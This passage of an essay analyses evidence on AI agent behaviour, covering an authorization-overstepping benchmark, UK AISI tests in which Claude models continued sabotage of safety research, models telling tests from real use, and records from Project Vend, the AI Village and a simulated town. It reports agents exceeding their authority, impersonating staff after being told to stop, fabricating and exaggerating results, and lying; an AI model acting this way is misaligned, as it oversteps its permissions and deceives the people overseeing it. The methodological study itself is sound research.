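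They then compared individuals with groups in six existing data sets. In one, 78 people, including patients with anxiety or depression and healthy volunteers, rated their symptoms four times a day for 30 days. Comparing people on a single occasion gave an average correlation of 0.75 between depressed mood and loss of pleasure. Following each person over time gave an average of 0.47, with a standard deviation of 0.23 between people. With about 130 independent ratings per person, chance alone would produce a standard deviation of about 0.07, so most of this spread probably reflects real differences. The two symptoms rose and fell together in some people and were almost unrelated in others. *Person, Population, Mechanism. Three Main Branches of Psychological Science* adds that fear and avoidance correlated positively in every comparison between people, but negatively within a few individuals.

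Fisher and colleagues also found that group and individual averages matched on 14 of 15 measures. This match is less reassuring than it seems, because both sets of averages came from essentially the same table of ratings, one averaged by row and the other by column, and so could hardly have differed much.

Peter Molenaar had explained why such mismatches should be common. A result about a population applies to each member only if the process is ergodic. *Ergodicity in psychology* (Hamaker and Schuurman, 2025) explains that this requires the process to be stationary in every individual and all individuals to have the same averages, variances and correlations. A difference in averages alone can reverse a result. In the paper's invented example, everyone feels calmer after a drink, but anxious people drink more, so drinking is associated with more anxiety across the population. Molenaar and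 Campbell conclude in *The new person-specific paradigm in psychology* that when these conditions fail, researchers have to study variation within individuals instead.

An operator could make this error with agents. Suppose agents with large memory files report more of their mistakes than agents with small ones, because firms that keep large files also write careful instructions. Each agent might still report fewer of its mistakes as its file grows, because old notes crowd out the instructions. An operator who enlarged Cedar's memory to improve its reporting would then make its reporting worse.

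Adolf and Fried, in *Ergodicity is sufficient but not necessary for group-to-individual generalizability*, argue that Fisher and colleagues set too strict a condition. Group data can support conclusions about individuals if the analysis accounts for how the individuals differ. Randomised trials do part of this by design, because random assignment balances the differences and gives the average effect on individuals. This seems right, and more encouraging for agents than for people. Deployments of one model share the same weights, and an operator can list many of the remaining differences, such as instructions, tools and clients. But the method requires data from several deployments that differ in those ways.

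### Do agents overstep because of the model or the task?

*Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* tests agents on 648 tasks, each with a legitimate solution and a tempting shortcut that exceeds the agent's authority. In one task, the agent has to draft a follow-up email from a contact record. An agent that oversteps also looks through private customer history and a manager's mailbox. On tasks where models overstepped at least once, they did so in 83–86% of attempts, which might suggest a fixed trait.

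That figure covers only the three models that overstepped most often. For the other ten, the figures range from about 44% to 77%. One of the three, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, overstepped in 57% of all attempts and at least once on 66% of tasks. If the risk had been the same on every task, it would have overstepped at least once on 97% of them, so it evidently overstepped nearly every time on some tasks and hardly ever on others. Differences between tasks accounted for about 70% to 80% of the variation in its behaviour, depending on the assumed distribution of risks.

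Overall rates of overstepping also varied between models, from 3% to 61%. If each model counts equally, differences between models account for about 13% of the variation between attempts. On 86% of the tasks, at least one of eight models succeeded without overstepping, so the tasks generally did not require it.

The answer depends partly on whether different models overstep on the same tasks. If they do, the tasks explain most of the pattern. If each model oversteps on its own set of tasks, the models have if–then patterns like those of the children at Mischel's camp. A table of every model's result on every task could separate these possibilities, but average rates can't.

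The researchers also ran four of the models with a more elaborate harness, in which one component plans the work and another carries it out. The rates of overstepping changed considerably:

| Model | Basic harness | Planner and executor |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 61% | 8% |
| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | 43% | 26% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 39% | 7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12% | 21% |

The Llama model overstepped least with the basic harness, but with the planner it overstepped more than two of the other three models. Mischel described this kind of change in rank in people, but here part of the explanation is that agents with the planner achieved much less, and an agent that does little has few chances to overstep. Among attempts in which the first Qwen model stayed within its authority, the success rate fell from 94% with the basic harness to 23% with the planner.

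The choice of tasks may also have raised some rates. The researchers kept a task only if agents overstepped in at least two of eight trial attempts, and the Qwen model with the highest rate made four of those eight attempts. They describe the benchmark as a stress test and warn against using it to estimate how often agents overstep in ordinary work. The evidence supports a fairly specific disposition, which is that Sonnet 4.6 with this harness takes useful but unauthorised access more often than not when it is within reach.

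### Retesting a model

The same study repeated the whole benchmark four times, and each model's overall rate varied by less than two percentage points. The researchers take this as evidence that overstepping is persistent, but the average over so many tasks would be stable anyway. If Sonnet 4.6 had faced the same 57% risk on every task, with each attempt independent, its overall rate over 648 tasks would have varied by about 1.9 points. The recurrence on individual tasks is much better evidence of persistence.

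Kang and colleagues found that restarting a model changed its rate of compliant decisions by less than one point, but this result has a similar limit. Both results show that models behave consistently when they repeat one set of tasks, not whether a model that ranks as cautious on those tasks would also rank as cautious on others, or on the same tasks in different words. To find out, a researcher could split the scenarios by type, write several versions of each, and check whether the models' ranking stays the same across types and versions.

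UK AISI's *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research* shows how much the type of scenario can matter. It describes tests of four Claude models as research agents inside an AI company. When the models started a task from the beginning, none sabotaged it. The testers then gave them tasks in which an earlier agent's reasoning and actions had already begun an act of sabotage. Mythos Preview actively continued it in 7% of cases, Sonnet 4.6 in 4%, Opus 4.6 in 3% and Opus 4.7 in none. Repeating the first set of tasks more times might never have revealed these differences.

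### When an agent suspects a test

An agent may also behave differently because it thinks someone is testing it. UK AISI found that all four models, when asked, could reliably tell its scenarios from records of real use. This doesn't prove that a model notices the difference unprompted, or that it behaves better when it does. But the testers can't rule out either possibility, so they advise caution in interpreting the results.

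Suppose a model reports 95% of its mistakes when it suspects a test and 75% when it doesn't. It suspects a test in 60% of test sessions and in 5% of sessions at work. Its reporting rates are then

in tests: 0.60 × 95% + 0.40 × 75% = 87%

at work: 0.05 × 95% + 0.95 × 75% = 76%

The 95% interval runs from about 80% to 94% with 100 independent test sessions, and from 86.3% to 87.7% with 10,000. The 11-point gap is the same in both cases, so the extra sessions only make the auditor more confident in a figure that is wrong for ordinary work.

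Testing more agents doesn't help either, so this problem differs from having too few agents. If a hundred models all behave better under observation, their average will also be too favourable. A clean record has the same problem. If a model completed each of UK AISI's 297 scenarios once without sabotage, and the scenarios were independent, the rule of three would put the upper limit on its sabotage rate at about 1%, but only for scenarios that the model can recognise as tests.

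Excluding sessions in which the model mentions a test removes only part of the error. If the model in the example mentions half of its suspicions, the remaining test sessions still give a rate of about 84%. Training a model not to mention tests could make this worse, because the auditor could no longer identify the affected sessions.

A more promising approach is to make the test resemble the work. An auditor could plant errors in Cedar's real ledger during an ordinary week and see whether Cedar reports the mistakes it makes as a result. The auditor could also ask the same model to sort planted cases from real ones. If it does no better than chance, suspicion of a test is unlikely to explain a difference in behaviour between the two.

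Biologists can compare the same animals in captivity and in the wild. *Behaviour in captivity predicts some aspects of natural behaviour, but not others* found repeatabilities of 0.25 to 0.32 for crickets' shyness, activity and exploration in the laboratory, but those measurements only partly predicted how the crickets behaved in the wild. An agent's repeatable behaviour in tests may likewise predict only some of its behaviour at work, and finding out which parts requires comparing the two.

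An agent can also mistake real work for a test, as Mythos 5 seems to have done in the incident that worried Anthropic most. A working agent's log includes these mistakes as often as they happen in that job, so they don't bias the estimate of how the agent behaves there. They could bias a prediction of how it would behave for another client, whose books might look more or less like a test.

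## Records of agents at work: shops and a shared village

In 2025, Anthropic let its model Claude run a small shop in its San Francisco office, and the shop went from losing money to making money. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, is one of the best-documented agents to have done a real job for months. Anthropic ran the project with Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems by putting them in charge of real businesses. But this was a single shop, and almost everything about it changed as its results improved.

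### How the shop improved

Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes the first phase, in which Claudius ran the shop for about a month. It was good at finding suppliers, but it gave discounts to people who pressed for them and ignored an offer of $100 for drinks that cost $15. Its biggest loss came from selling metal cubes for less than it had paid for them. When an employee questioned whether a staff discount made sense when nearly every customer was staff, Claudius announced a plan to end discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

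A sequel, also called *Project Vend* (2025), covers the second phase, when weeks with a loss became rare. By then a good deal was different:

| | First phase | Second phase |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Sonnet 4, then Sonnet 4.5 |
| Procedures | None for quoting prices | Claudius had to check prices and delivery times before quoting |
| Tools | Web search, notes, email, Slack | Also a customer database, a web browser, payment links, and a record of what each item had cost |
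| Other agents | None | A supervisor, Seymour Cash, and a merchandise designer, Clothius |
| Sites | San Francisco | A second machine in San Francisco, and one each in New York and London |
| Customers | Staff eager to trick the agent | Staff who had begun to tire of pressing for discounts |

Anthropic says the phases aren't completely cleanly separated, because it changed the setup throughout. It counts the compulsory procedures among the most useful changes, and thinks the supervisor didn't help much and may have done harm. These opinions deserve some weight because they come from people who read the agents' messages, but they can't be confirmed from the sales figures. Even if each row of the table were a simple on/off switch, there would be 64 possible combinations, and the shop went through only a few of them, in one order.

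The profit figures also combine all the sites. If the customers in New York and London were easier to deal with, total profit could have risen without any improvement at the original shop.

### Fewer discounts, more refunds

Seymour Cash, a supervisor running on the same model as Claudius, set Claudius's sales targets and ruled on its requests to treat customers leniently. After Cash arrived, the number of discounts fell by about 80% and the number of free items by half, but the number of refunds tripled and the number of store credits doubled. Measuring only discounts would have made Cash look more successful than it was. Cash turned down more than 100 of Claudius's requests for leniency and approved about eight times as many.

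Whether the shop became less generous overall depends on how much each kind of concession cost. Suppose that before Cash arrived, discounts cost the shop *D* dollars a month, free items *G*, refunds *R* and store credits *C*. If the average size of each stayed the same, then

monthly saving = 0.8*D* + 0.5*G* − 2*R* − *C*

The same percentages could mean that the shop gave away more than before or less. If it had started with $500 of discounts, $100 of free items, $300 of refunds and $200 of credits, it would have given away $350 more. If it had started with $1,000 of discounts and $100 of each of the others, it would have saved $550.

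They are also percentage changes in counts, which tend to rise as a shop grows. If orders tripled over the same period, then refunds per order did not change, credits per order fell by a third, and discounts per order fell by 93%, which would make the supervisor look much better.

A better measure would be the total value of all concessions per dollar of sales. Anthropic suspects that many of the agents' problems came from their training to be helpful. An agent that generally tends to please customers may switch to refunds when someone restricts discounts, and a measure that covers only discounts would miss this. Profit would be a poor measure of the supervisor's effect because it also depends on suppliers, prices and merchandise sales.

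### What would have happened without the supervisor

The shop might have improved anyway. An interrupted time series is a common way to allow for this when a change has a known date. It has the same form as the AB design in single-case research, but analysts often apply it to changes that nobody made as an experiment. The analyst fits a line to the results before the change, extends it, and compares it with what happened next. One version is

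*yₜ* = *a* + *bt* + *cSₜ* + *d*(*t* − *T*)*Sₜ* + *εₜ*

Here *yₜ* is the result in week *t*, *T* is the week of the change, and *Sₜ* is 0 before the change and 1 from then on. The coefficient *a* is the starting level, *b* is the existing trend, *c* is the jump at the change, *d* is the change in the trend, and *εₜ* is random variation.

Suppose the shop's profit margin was −20% in week 1 and rose by one point a week until week 24, and a supervisor who had no effect arrived in week 13. The average margin was −14.5% in the first 12 weeks and −2.5% in the next 12. Comparing the averages would suggest that the supervisor added 12 points, whereas the interrupted time series would correctly show no effect. However, the method assumes that the old trend would have continued without the supervisor, and a shop that recovers quickly from −20% may level off for reasons unrelated to the supervisor. The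 method also can't separate the supervisor's effect from that of a new model or tool that arrived in the same week.

A second shop without a supervisor would help with both problems. Ecologists call this a before-after-control-impact design, or BACI. Stewart-Oaten, Murdoch and Parker (1986), in *Environmental Impact Assessment*, proposed a version for judging whether a power plant has changed the number of animals in the sea nearby. They were replying to Hurlbert, who had argued that nobody could validly test for such an effect with one affected site and one control site. Their method has four steps:

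1. Choose a control site that shares the affected site's weather and seasons but is largely beyond the plant's influence.
2. Sample both sites at the same time, on many dates before and after the plant starts up.
3. For each date, subtract the control site's result from the affected site's. However many samples there are from that date, they give one number.
4. Compare the average difference before the start-up with the average difference after it.

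Invented profit margins for two shops show how this works:

| | Before the supervisor | After | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shop that gets a supervisor | −10% | 5% | 15 points |
| Shop that doesn't | −5% | 6% | 11 points |
| Difference | −5 points | −1 point | 4 points |

The estimated effect is 4 points, because the other shop improved by 11 points without a supervisor.

This assumes that the difference between the shops would otherwise have stayed the same, which can depend on the scale of measurement. For one small crustacean-like animal near the San Onofre nuclear plant in California, the difference between the two sites varied with the size of both populations, and taking logarithms largely fixed this. Profits in dollars could have the same problem, since a good week adds more at a busy shop than at a quiet one. For a species of worm, the difference was already changing steadily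 before the plant opened, and Stewart-Oaten and colleagues advised leaving such species out of the analysis.

The differences on separate dates also have to be nearly independent. Stewart-Oaten and colleagues argued that only large, local and long-lasting disturbances seriously violate this assumption. They thought such disturbances unusual in the open ocean, where moving water and animals soon even things out. Nothing similar happens in an agent's memory. If Claudius writes down that a certain customer always gets half price, the note can affect every later week at that shop without affecting any other shop. I therefore expect two agents' shops to violate the assumption more often than two patches of sea.

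Even in ecology, the method seems to give too many false positives. In *On Rejection Rates of Paired Intervention Analysis*, Murtaugh (2001) applied a permutation version to 154 pairs of real ecological series. In 61 pairs, neither site had been disturbed, so Murtaugh assigned an imaginary intervention at the midpoint. At the 5% level, the test found an effect in 20% of these pairs, compared with 30% of the pairs in which one site had a real intervention. Correcting for autocorrelation reduced the 20% only to 15%. A stricter method, which allowed for sites drifting apart on their own, found no effects in the undisturbed pairs but few in the others. The 154 pairs came from 13 sources, so the exact percentages are uncertain. Still, Murtaugh seems right that a test probably needs several units to detect real effects without giving too many false positives.

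An average can also stay the same while something important changes. *Beyond BACI* (1991) describes designs for detecting changes in how much a population varies over time. At an Andon Labs shop, an agent declared a happy hour and agreed to sell everything for $1, including a Tesla Cybertruck. It later estimated that the orders would cost about $493,000, against $40 of revenue, and cancelled them. A supervisor who prevented only such episodes might barely change profit in a typical week but still be well worth having.

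### The machines that could have served as controls

Project Vend had no comparison with a similar shop that ran over the same months without a supervisor. According to Andon Labs' *Safety Report* (2025), by August 2025 the company had installed seven vending machines in the offices of AI companies and similar firms, and had used six models. One deployment had a supervising agent, and Andon Labs could have used the others to measure how much shops improved without one. Comparing them would have largely removed the effects of any changes common to every site, such as better tools or office workers getting bored with tricking vending machines.

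They would have been imperfect controls because the sites had different customers and sometimes different models, and Andon Labs' staff regularly stepped in to help. None of the agents had made a meaningful profit by then. Anthropic's own shops in New York and London would have been worse controls because Claudius ran those too, so a new instruction or a note in its memory could have affected all of them at once.

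An analyst could also have used the other machines for a check like Murtaugh's, by taking pairs that never had a supervisor, pretending that one arrived on some date, and counting how often the method found an effect. But even if all seven machines had been separate deployments, the one with a supervisor would have had a one in seven chance of improving most by luck. Introducing supervisors at several shops on randomly chosen dates would give stronger evidence.

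By June 2026, Andon Labs was running whole stores and cafés with agents. Its co-founder Lukas Petersson told Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine*, that he didn't think humans could do much better than the machine at Anthropic. A matched shop with a human manager could test this informed opinion. Petersson also advised large companies to let an AI run a shadow copy of the business. The copy would face the same market in the same weeks, as a control should, but customers could not react to its decisions.

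Andon Labs' café in Stockholm shows that even the "before" period can be a misleading baseline. Its agent, Mona, made more than $5,700 in sales in the first weeks, but less than $5,000 remained of a budget of over $21,000, according to Daily Sabah's *Meet Mona*. Much of the money had gone on one-time setup costs, so the balance would later fall more slowly even if Mona learned nothing.

### The AI Village's two fundraisers

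The AI Village has far more agents than Project Vend, but they share one environment. AI Digest has run it since April 2, 2025. Each agent has its own computer, internet access and memory, and they all talk in a group chat. AI Digest gives them open-ended goals, such as selling merchandise or organising an event. Its *AI Village dataset* lists one village, 31 agents, about 45 goals, 37,000 sessions of computer use and more than a million turns.

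In 2025 the agents raised about $2,000 for charity. In 2026 a newer team spent a similar number of hours on the same task and raised $510. Tekofsky (2026), in *More capable AI, less money raised*, describes several differences that could explain the drop:

- Fewer people were excited to follow along, and viewers had been the main source of donations in 2025. An AI fundraiser was also no longer a novelty.
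- In 2025, humans could join the chat, prod the agents and help them. In 2026 only agents could use it.
- The 2026 agents had just spent a week interacting with agents outside the village, and they aimed most of their promotion at other AIs.
- The teams had different strengths. Claude Sonnet 3.7 gained hundreds of Twitter followers in 2025, while GPT-5.4 gained barely ten in 2026.

Chance could also have played a part, because one generous donor can make a large difference to a total of $2,000.

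Tekofsky considers the smaller audience the main reason, and concludes that 2025's AI was obviously not better at fundraising. She also compares the village to anthropological fieldwork and says that it can't cleanly isolate causes. Her point about causes is well supported, but her conclusion about fundraising goes a little beyond what the fundraisers show. The newer agents made several websites, a promotional video and a quiz, so they were clearly more capable in general. But asking other AIs for money is a poor way to raise it, and an older team might have avoided that mistake.

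Visitor numbers would help to test the audience explanation. If a quarter as many people visited in 2026 as in 2025, $510 is about what the 2025 agents would have raised at their rate per visitor. The organisers could also open the chat to humans on randomly chosen days. A better test would be to run an old team and a new one at the same time, since retired agents can return with their memories intact. Both teams would then face the same public, though they might compete for donors and the old team would remember its first attempt.

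The village already has some comparisons of this kind. Claude Sonnet 3.7 stayed for months as newer models arrived, so it works as a concurrent baseline. In a chess tournament, Claude Opus 4.5 played 15 matches and Sonnet 3.7 played 8. When the agents built a digital museum, Opus 4.5 made 18 exhibits and Sonnet 3.7 made 8. Both agents were working on the same goal at the same time, so changes in the audience or the software can't easily explain these gaps, but each comparison is still between one instance of each model.

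AI Digest publishes a changelog of dated changes to prompts, tools, memory and the roster of agents, and tells researchers to read it before making comparisons over time. An interrupted time series needs those dates, but a control would require a second village that didn't get the changes.

### One instance behind each character

Viewers of the village soon come to see the agents as characters. In *The Persona-lities of the AI Village*, Tekofsky sketches 11 models by family, describing OpenAI's as confused spreadsheet enthusiasts, Anthropic's as earnest workhorses, and Google's Gemini as a tortured artist. The village had hosted 19 models by the end of 2025. But Tekofsky points out in *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?* that each model had only one persistent instance, with one set of memories.

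| Sketch | Clearest examples | Later versions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini agents despair and believe that their computers are broken | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro persisted without distress; Gemini 3.1 kept a list of discussions to avoid for the sake of its sanity |
| OpenAI agents abandon the goal to work on spreadsheets | o3 and GPT-5 | GPT-5.2 had not done so by the end of 2025; GPT-5.4 kept itself busy by repeatedly searching the village's history |
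| Claude agents exaggerate their results | Opus 4 | Opus 4.1 seemed similar |

Gemini 2.5 Pro spent two weeks convinced that it was trapped, and published a plea for help, although its problem was mostly that it was failing to click buttons. The agents write their own memories, and after Gemini had recorded 37 faults in its software, it expected the next missed click to be a fault too. If a human then told it that the software was fine, that added only one line to a memory that already held dozens about faults. Tekofsky asks whether a fresh copy of Gemini, without that memory, would have come to believe the same thing. We can't tell from the village, because the model and its memory were always observed together.

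The agents also affect one another. When o3 invented a contact list of 93 people, the other agents believed it was real and lost more than eight hours. Gemini's complaints led others to doubt their own computers. If five agents report broken software in the same week, that may be one event rather than five, and telling which would require a controlled test with interacting copies. As a first step, the organisers repeated a gaming contest without the shared chat. The agents then stayed with the first game they found, whereas in the village they had copied one another's choices.

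Later versions of a model count as replication only for some claims. Gemini 3 Pro is a different model, so its calm doesn't show that Gemini 2.5 Pro's despair was a fluke. Testing that would require more instances of Gemini 2.5 Pro. For a claim about Google's models in general, each version is a new unit, but it adds only weak evidence because successive versions probably share much of their training and join the same village with many of the same neighbours. Tekofsky couldn't tell what the major differences between Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 were, so the two may provide little more evidence than one model would.

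Observers' expectations may also make models from the same developer look more alike. When GPT-5 joined and started its first goal by creating a spreadsheet, Tekofsky joked that it was true to its lineage, though many sensible projects begin that way. GPT-5 did go on to neglect its goals for spreadsheets, so the early impression held up. A fairer test would remove the agents' names from the transcripts and ask readers to guess the developer. If readers guessed correctly for models that weren't in the original sketches, the family resemblance would be real, at least inside this village.

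### Two agents observed on their own

Some reports follow a single agent in more detail. *Springdrift* (Brady, 2026) describes a system for running long-lived agents and one operator's use of it over 23 days, 19 of which had the system running. The log has 24,035 entries about the agent's individual steps and 494 summaries of completed work. Brady searched the summaries for words related to diagnosis, found 98 matches, and chose five episodes to present. In one, the agent noticed that its sub-agents could insert messages that looked like the operator's. The operator confirmed the flaw and removed the tool that allowed it.

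That episode is impressive and establishes that this agent could find a security flaw in its own design. But five episodes chosen because they were interesting can't show how often its diagnoses were right. Checking a random 30 of the 98 would give at least a rough figure. Brady calls the evidence anecdotal and says that nobody has tested which parts of the system mattered.

The operating statistics need similar care. The summaries class 77.5% of the work as successful, but the system's own archiving process writes them. The system's safety checks rejected or modified 37% of what they examined, partly because Brady was still adjusting the thresholds and trying different providers. The agent used seven models in those 23 days. Because the 37% comes from a period of development, there's little reason to expect the same figure the next month.

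Safdar and Saadeldin (2026), in *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent*, had one agent design an unusual image-recognition network. Over ten weeks the agent ran about 100 experiments in sequence, keeping each change that improved the network and discarding the rest. After quick early gains it got stuck, and in one stretch of 29 experiments, only 6 led to an improvement. The researchers then gave it access to published papers, and 8 of the next 21 experiments succeeded.

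The paper's abstract attributes the recovery to giving the agent more ways to act. Its limitations section is more cautious, because the researchers let the agent edit code and told it to look for new mechanisms at the same time. The recovery itself is also less certain than it seems. Fisher's exact test, which assumes independent experiments, gives a *p*-value of about 0.2 for 6 of 29 against 8 of 21. These experiments weren't independent, since each built on the last success, and improvements may also get harder to find as the network gets better. The kind of experiment the agent proposed changed much more clearly. The share of its proposals that changed the code rose from 5% before the switch to 76% afterwards, which is unsurprising if it had just been given permission to edit code.

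The study also shows that an agent's workflow can easily be mistaken for its disposition. The agent nearly always proposed small changes to its best design so far. But the rules allowed only one current design and one experiment at a time, so any agent that followed them would have looked cautious. Safdar and Saadeldin attribute most of the caution to these rules and the rest to the agent, which avoided bold ideas for several turns after one failed, even when the rules permitted them. This division is their judgment from a single run, and they say they don't know how much another run would differ. They predict that the same pattern of early gains, stagnation and recovery will appear on comparable problems, and invite others to test this.

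### Possible behaviours and how they come about

A single good record can establish that a behaviour is possible. Tekofsky calls the village's events existence proofs, which seems the right term. For example, according to PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed*, Mona impersonated Andon Labs employees in emails to the alcohol licensing department, on the theory that officials would answer a human name faster. After being told to stop, it did so again under another colleague's name. This one case is enough to show that telling an agent to stop may not be enough, but not how often it fails.

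The same applies to deliberate fabrication. The village's organisers reviewed 109,000 summaries of agents' reasoning and found 64 cases in which an agent expressed an intention to make something up and then did. This shows that agents in the village can fabricate deliberately, but the ratio of about 1 in 1,700 isn't the rate for any particular model. Agents also made false claims without expressing any such intention.

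An existence proof holds only if the event really happened. AI Digest warns that agents often misreport what they did, and advises researchers to check the screenshots. The organisers have been wrong too. When the agents once asked for help finding a missing file, the organisers assumed that o3 had made it up, as it had made up many other things. The file existed, but o3 had forgotten to name it.

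A detailed log can also show how a behaviour developed. Gemini 3.1's memory contained a dramatic warning that certain discussions could cause "context collapse within the simulation". In earlier versions of the memory, the organisers found an ordinary note to avoid discussions in which agents were only talking to themselves. The dramatic wording appeared when Gemini compressed its memory. This is quite good evidence about the cause in that one case, because there are versions from before and after the compression.

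Anthropic knows the sequence of one strange episode with Claudius almost hour by hour, but it doesn't know what triggered it. On March 31, 2025, Claudius imagined a conversation with a nonexistent Andon Labs employee, and by the next morning it was promising to deliver products in person, wearing a blue blazer. It recovered after noticing that it was April Fool's Day. Anthropic declined to predict from this one example that other agents would have similar crises.

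These records are also a good source of hypotheses. Petersson's conference talk *Vending-Bench* (2026) describes turning the operating histories of real businesses into evaluations that anyone can repeat. Andon Labs already has a simulated vending business, and Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* reports that each model's score there is an average over five runs of a simulated year. Even five runs give some idea of how much runs differ, which Claudius's shop could not.

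One candidate for such a test is the set of errors made by an agent called Vendo, which took orders from about 25 Fortune journalists before a conference. It lost track of several orders, recorded items as bought when they weren't, and ordered everything the night before. Petersson told Lichtenberg that the agent gets overwhelmed by many requests at once. But the journalists were also trying to trick it, in one case with a forged letter from the hotel. A simulation could vary the number of requests and the number of tricks separately, and show which leads an agent to record purchases it never made.

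## Running copies and restarting from a saved state

Anthropic observed one Claudius, but it could have started ten more with the same model, instructions and memory. An ecologist can't copy a lake or a doctor a patient in this way. An operator can also restore an agent to a saved state and run it from there many times.

Every copy of a model has the same weights, the numbers that determine how it turns input into output, so observing one copy might be enough to draw conclusions about the others.

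### Ten runs of one agent

Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, measured how much scores vary between runs of the same agent. They tested three models on the 500 coding tasks of SWE-bench Verified, each in two harnesses and at two temperature settings, and ran every combination ten times. For each combination, the best and worst overall scores were between 2.2 and 6.0 points apart, and the standard deviation was typically about 1.5 points. With that standard deviation, two runs of the same agent differ by more than 3 points about one time in six, so a new version that scores 3 points higher in a single run may be no better.

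The shortcut therefore works fairly well for a model's average on a fixed set of tasks, but much less well for a single task. DeepSWE-preview solved 34% of the tasks on average in one of the harnesses. In five attempts, it solved 53% of them at least once and 15.5% every time, so its result varied between attempts on 37% of the tasks. Devstral-2, a stronger model, had mixed results on 27%.

A long-running agent is more like one attempt at one task than an average over 500 tasks. The 500 tasks start separately, so good luck on one cancels bad luck on another. Within a single attempt, everything the model writes becomes part of its later input. Bjarnason and colleagues found that two attempts at the same task often diverge within the first few percent of the text, and that these differences grow into different strategies. Their harnesses never shortened the history, so the experiment doesn't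 measure any extra variation caused by an agent summarising its own history, which most agents that run for months have to do.

Setting the temperature to 0, so that the model always picks the most probable next word, doesn't make the copies behave identically. Rounding errors and the way servers group requests still cause differences. In the other harness, DeepSWE-preview's ten scores at temperature 0 ranged from 18.2% to 21.4%. The agent also performed much worse at this setting, averaging 20.4%, compared with 31.4% at its recommended temperature.

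### One reported run per town

Differences between runs could matter more when agents live together for weeks. Akkil, Kokku and colleagues (2026), in *Emergence World*, put ten agents at a time in a simulated town for 15 days. The agents could trade, vote, steal and burn down buildings, and they died if they ran out of energy. The towns had the same rules and roles, and differed only in the models behind the agents:

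| Model | Agents alive after 15 days | Violence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | None |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 | Extreme |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0 | Extreme |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 | Low |
| Mixture of all four | 3 | Medium |

For claims about how a model's town develops, each town is one observation, because its ten agents share a government and an economy and interact with each other. Akkil and colleagues say they ran each configuration "several times" and that the broad outcome was consistent, but they report figures from one representative run of each. They make no statistical claims about how the models rank.

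That caution seems right. If "several" meant five runs per model, five surviving Claude towns and five collapsed Grok towns would be good evidence that the two differ (*p* = 0.008). But five collapses out of five would still be compatible with Grok towns surviving up to 45% of the time. The detailed figures are even weaker evidence, because a run can be typical in one respect and unusual in another. The Claude town had no crimes but the most confirmed lies. These included 18 cases in which an agent begged for credits while hiding its own, but another run might have had 5 or 40 such cases.

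The mixed town gives a more direct reason to doubt that one agent can represent its model. Three of its agents ran on Gemini, and they committed 114, 102 and 3 crimes, which made up 7.8%, 3.1% and 0.6% of their actions. They had different roles, so they weren't exact copies, but they shared a model, a town and a set of rules. An observer who followed only the third agent would have greatly underestimated how often the other two committed crimes.

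Akkil and colleagues also report that agents running on Grok broke the rules in 4.6% of their actions in their own town and 0.4% in the mixed one. They suggest that better-behaved neighbours restrained them. This may be true, but they compared only two towns, and the mixed town had only three Grok agents.

### Copies that talk and copies that work alone

A controlled experiment can test whether company changes an agent. Zheng, Luo and Luu (2026), in *Social Interaction Breaks Replicate Independence in Controlled-Clone LLM Agents*, started each run of their test, SocCogEval, with eight copies of one model, Qwen3-122B. The copies differed only in a private briefing, of which there were two versions. A run went like this:

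1. Each copy fills in a ten-question personality questionnaire, with answers from 1 to 5.
2. The copies split into two groups of four, one for each briefing.
3. For 30 rounds, they talk in pairs within their group about how to divide a budget, and store memories of what they discussed.
4. Each copy fills in the questionnaire again.

The questions have nothing to do with the budget. The drift of one copy is the sum of the absolute changes in its five personality scores:

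*d* = |change in trait 1| + … + |change in trait 5|

Zheng and colleagues averaged *d* over the eight copies to get one number per run. They used two scenarios, a community grant and a company's plan for adopting AI, and compared the results with those from copies that had the same briefings but no conversations. Later they added a third condition, in which each copy reasoned about the budget alone for 30 rounds.

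| Condition | Runs per scenario | Average drift, community grant | Average drift, company plan |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Briefing only | 5 | 0.76 | 0.71 |
| 30 rounds alone | 5 | 1.45 | 1.43 |
| 30 rounds of conversation | 8 | 1.68 | 1.63 |

Even copies that did nothing between the questionnaires drifted by more than 0.7, because their answers are partly random. Conversation added 0.917 in the first scenario and 0.912 in the second. A permutation test on whole runs gives *p*-values of 0.0008 and 0.0039. In the first scenario, every run with conversation drifted more than every run without it, which gives the lowest *p*-value possible for those 13 runs. The effect is consistent but small, at about 0.18 points per trait on a five-point scale.

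The copies with only a briefing are a poor control for conversation, though, because nothing new entered their context. If 30 rounds of any activity change the answers, the change will look like an effect of company in this comparison. The copies that worked alone are a better control, because they had the same briefings, memory system and number of calls to the model as the copies with partners. They drifted by 0.688 and 0.713 more than the copies with only a briefing, which is about three quarters of the whole effect. The remaining differences between the copies with partners and those that worked alone, 0.230 and 0.200, were not significant (*p* = 0.14 and 0.39). Combining the two scenarios gives a *p*-value of about 0.1.

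The presence of other agents may still have some effect of its own. The 95% intervals for the remaining difference run from slightly below zero to about 0.5, which would be more than half of the total difference. Given how much the runs varied, researchers would need roughly 20 runs per condition in the first scenario and 50 in the second to have a fair chance of detecting a difference of this size. The solo runs also took place later, with different server settings, and the researchers matched the number of calls but not the amount of text.

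The title also claims that interaction breaks independence. The drift results don't establish this, because eight copies could all change a great deal and still be independent of one another. The intraclass correlation within runs measures dependence more directly, and it was no higher among copies that talked. It was −0.08 in the first scenario and 0.03 in the second with conversation, and 0.13 and 0.04 without. Zheng and colleagues warn that treating the copies as independent could overstate the sample size by a factor of up to 1.91, but that factor comes from copies that never interacted.

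These correlations are imprecise because, with eight runs, the standard error is about 0.07. A true value of 0.1 is therefore possible, and eight copies would then provide less information than five independent ones. The calculation also treats all eight copies as one group, although they talked only in groups of four. Other results do suggest that group members' opinions on the topic they discussed were not independent, since the wording of those opinions became more alike over the 30 rounds of conversation, while the wording of copies working alone did not.

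The title overstates what the experiment shows, but the advice to count each run once is still sound. Even without a measured correlation, it is justified because the researchers assigned whole runs to either conversation or silence, and copies that talk can influence one another.

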